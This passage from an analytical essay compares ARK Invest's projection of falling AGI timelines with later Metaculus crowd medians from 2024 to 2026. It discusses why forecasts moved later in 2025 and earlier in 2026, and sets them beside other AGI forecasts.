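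These movements test ARK's claim that forecasters keep putting AGI too late, but not ARK's date for AGI. If the crowd switched to 2027 tomorrow, the error-continues line would look accurate even if AGI were still decades away. Only a system that meets the question's criteria can test the date, and the question was still open in the newest copy of the Metaculus page, from some time between July and October 2026.

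### Both lines against the later forecasts

The table compares the crowd's later medians with both lines. Most of the medians come from saved copies of Metaculus pages. The January 2026 figure comes from *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), and the March figure comes from Longterm Wiki. The figure for 4 September comes from a reader's comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The last column uses the exponential curve measured from June 2020.

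| When | Crowd's median date | Years remaining | Well-tuned line | Error-continues line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1 January 2032 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Late January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 4 September 2026 | February 2033 | 6.4 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
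| Between July and October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 4.0–4.4 | 5.2–5.5 | 1.9–2.2 |

The error-continues line was too low every time, by as much as five years. It came closest in February 2025, the only reading where it was more accurate than the well-tuned line, and anyone who checked ARK's chart that month might have thought ARK was right. The well-tuned line was sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with an average error of a little over a year, compared with a little over three years for the error-continues line.

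The order of the last two rows is uncertain. If the commenter copied the date correctly, the crowd still forecast 2033 on 4 September, and the drop to 2030 probably came in the following weeks. Otherwise, the forecast moved to 2030 over the summer and back to 2033 by September. Either way, the newest forecast is more than a year below the well-tuned line and about two years above the other line.

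Most other versions of the second line did worse. Four of the five straight lines reached zero during 2024, but at the end of that year the crowd still expected to wait seven years. Two of the exponential curves reached a wait of one year by May and October 2026 respectively. The most accurate curve was based on the least data. It assumes that the wait shrinks at a rate of 25% a year, as it did in the nine months after GPT-4. For the newest reading it gives 3.6 to 3.9 years, about five months too short. But it also gives 4.7 years for October 2025, when the crowd expected 7.6, so the later close match looks like luck.

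Between January 2024 and the newest reading, the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved 14 months earlier, or about five months per year. ARK predicted that direction, but the pace was about a twenty-fifth of that in the period ARK measured, when the forecast moved by more than ten years per year. As of 4 September, the forecast date was still 13 months later than it had been in January 2024.

The median also doesn't show the biggest change, which is that forecasters came to see a long delay as less likely. In December 2024 the crowd gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by July 2027 and a 75% chance by April 2043. In the newest copy those dates are March 2028 and October 2036. The early date moved eight months later, partly because time had passed without AGI, while the late date moved six and a half years earlier.

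### Why the date moved later in 2025

The drop in the forecast at the start of 2025 followed OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalls that these models could suddenly do many things that earlier ones had failed at badly. The heads of large AI companies began to talk of AGI arriving within two to five years.

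Some of the rise that followed is expected, because a median moves later as time passes without AGI. If the crowd had put a 10% chance on AGI arriving between February and October 2025, which is probably an overestimate, this drift alone would have moved the median to 2031. The actual median was June 2033, which leaves about two years of the rise unexplained.

A few forecasters have explained why their dates moved. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), had thought that AI might by then succeed half the time at programming tasks that take a person eight hours. Progress was only somewhat faster than its historical rate, even though companies had greatly scaled up training, and Greenblatt concluded that AGI before 2029 was substantially less likely. According to Wiblin, the AI Futures Project had forgotten to allow for improvements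 getting harder to find as AI advances, and correcting this made its dates one to two years later. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that training models on checkable problems, such as maths and code, hadn't made them good at messier tasks like organising an event, which ruled out one route to very fast progress.

Wiblin guesses that the wider mood changed because the gain from reasoning models looked like a one-off. More than two-thirds of it seemed to come from letting the models think for longer. Companies could manage the increase from no thinking time to a minute, but the world doesn't have enough chips to go from one minute to a hundred for ordinary use. Wiblin wasn't confident in this explanation, since companies had always found something else to scale up. In a February update to the written version, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026), he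 added that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, according to the research group Epoch AI. If the worry about cost did push the Metaculus date back, some of that delay was probably a mistake.

The Metaculus crowd left a poor record of its reasons. Users can vote on "key factors" that might change the date, but these concern future changes to the forecast and so explain little about past ones. In March 2026, the factors with the most votes on the strong question were a Chinese war with Taiwan (84) and strict US regulation (52). Longterm Wiki's copy labels both, along with a collapse in AI funding, as bringing AGI earlier, so the labels may be the wrong way round. On the weak question, Anthony's page shows 22 votes for an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna and one for reliable AI agents.

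### Why it came forward in 2026

Many programmers changed their minds about AI before the crowd did. Wiblin (2026) recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, Karpathy compared their effect on his profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake. Wiblin credits the change to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, because people could finally give it a substantial project without expecting it to fail in the first five minutes. Yet in late January 2026, the crowd's date was the latest in the table.

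In early February, Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger coding models on the same day. According to Longterm Wiki's copy, the crowd's date was April 2033 on 26 February. By mid-March, it had moved to September 2032. The timing suggests a connection between the releases and the earlier date but doesn't establish one.

The AI Futures Project explained its own revision in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), which forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was new data from METR, a group that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human professional. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the time this length takes to double from five and a half months to four. He also lowered the length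 AI would have to reach from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Other forecasters moved the same way. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks a group of researchers who have published at least two dated forecasts. Only one of them moved to an earlier date in 2025, but everyone who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

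But these individuals were forecasting the automation of coding or office work. On the strong question, the Metaculus forecast was back at February 2033 by about June, and it was apparently still there in early September. One plausible reason is that better coding agents are weak evidence that a machine can build a model car or fool a skilled judge for two hours.

The drop to November 2030 is harder to explain, because nobody seems to have published a reason for it. If it came after 4 September, AI's progress in mathematics is an obvious candidate. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in September AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The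 strong question includes no test of research mathematics, but forecasters could reasonably take such results as a sign that AI would overcome the remaining obstacles sooner.

Todd's article also contains the best evidence for ARK's underlying idea, because it compares forecasts with what AI later did. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of that kind. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, a relatively bullish forecaster, expected AI to score 32% on a set of very hard maths problems by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. Nearly all of these forecast errors are in the direction ARK assumed.

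Even so, they didn't produce the steady fall that ARK's second line requires. For much of the 18 months that Todd reviews, the crowd moved its AGI date later while AI was beating forecasts on particular tests. Forecasters can underestimate next year's test scores and still decide, perhaps correctly, that such scores are weaker evidence about AGI than they had thought. They can also learn from their errors. Todd had expected a pace halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He says he corrected this by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards.

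### The weak question is still open

The weak question gives one of the few crowd dates that can already be checked. In March 2023 the crowd expected a weakly general system in a little over two years, around the middle of 2025, and the question was still open after that date. One miss doesn't make it a bad forecast, because it gave a large chance to later dates, but the crowd's date was too early, while ARK projects that the crowd's dates are too late.

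The wait then barely changed for three years. Metaculus put the date at 11 December 2026 in the winter of 2024–25, 17 October 2027 by late October 2025, and 23 June 2028 by about June 2026, each time about two years away. Only the newest copy differs, with a date of 3 September 2027, roughly a year ahead. An exponential decline would have eliminated most of the wait over those three years.

The crowd's forecasts have also become somewhat more consistent with one another. In October 2025 the crowd expected superintelligence 32.8 months after the weak system, which implies July 2030, almost three years before its date for the less demanding strong system. In the newest copy, the gap is 28.1 months, which implies January 2030, ten months before the strong system's date. Adding medians like this is rough, and far fewer people answer the superintelligence question, but the strong system's date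 may have moved earlier partly because forecasters were correcting this inconsistency.

### Other forecasts from 2026

Forecasts that use other definitions of AGI are much further apart than ARK's two lines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of a panel in April and May. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the panel's AGI must outperform the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median date was 2050, about 17 years later than the Metaculus date at the time, even though this definition requires no robot. But it includes professional work that the strong question leaves out, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

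At the other extreme, Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, with "AGI 2027", and gave no definition. Lee points out that without one, the prediction will be hard to mark a year later. By the report's own marking, two of its ten predictions for the previous year came true, five were partly right and three failed.

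A smaller Metaculus question is about how fast the world economy will be growing five years after AGI. In the newest Metaculus copy, only 35 people had answered, and their median was 7.4% a year, with an interquartile range of 3.4% to 11.6%. That is close to ARK's 7%, but ARK expects such growth this decade, whereas five years after the crowd's date for AGI would be late 2035.
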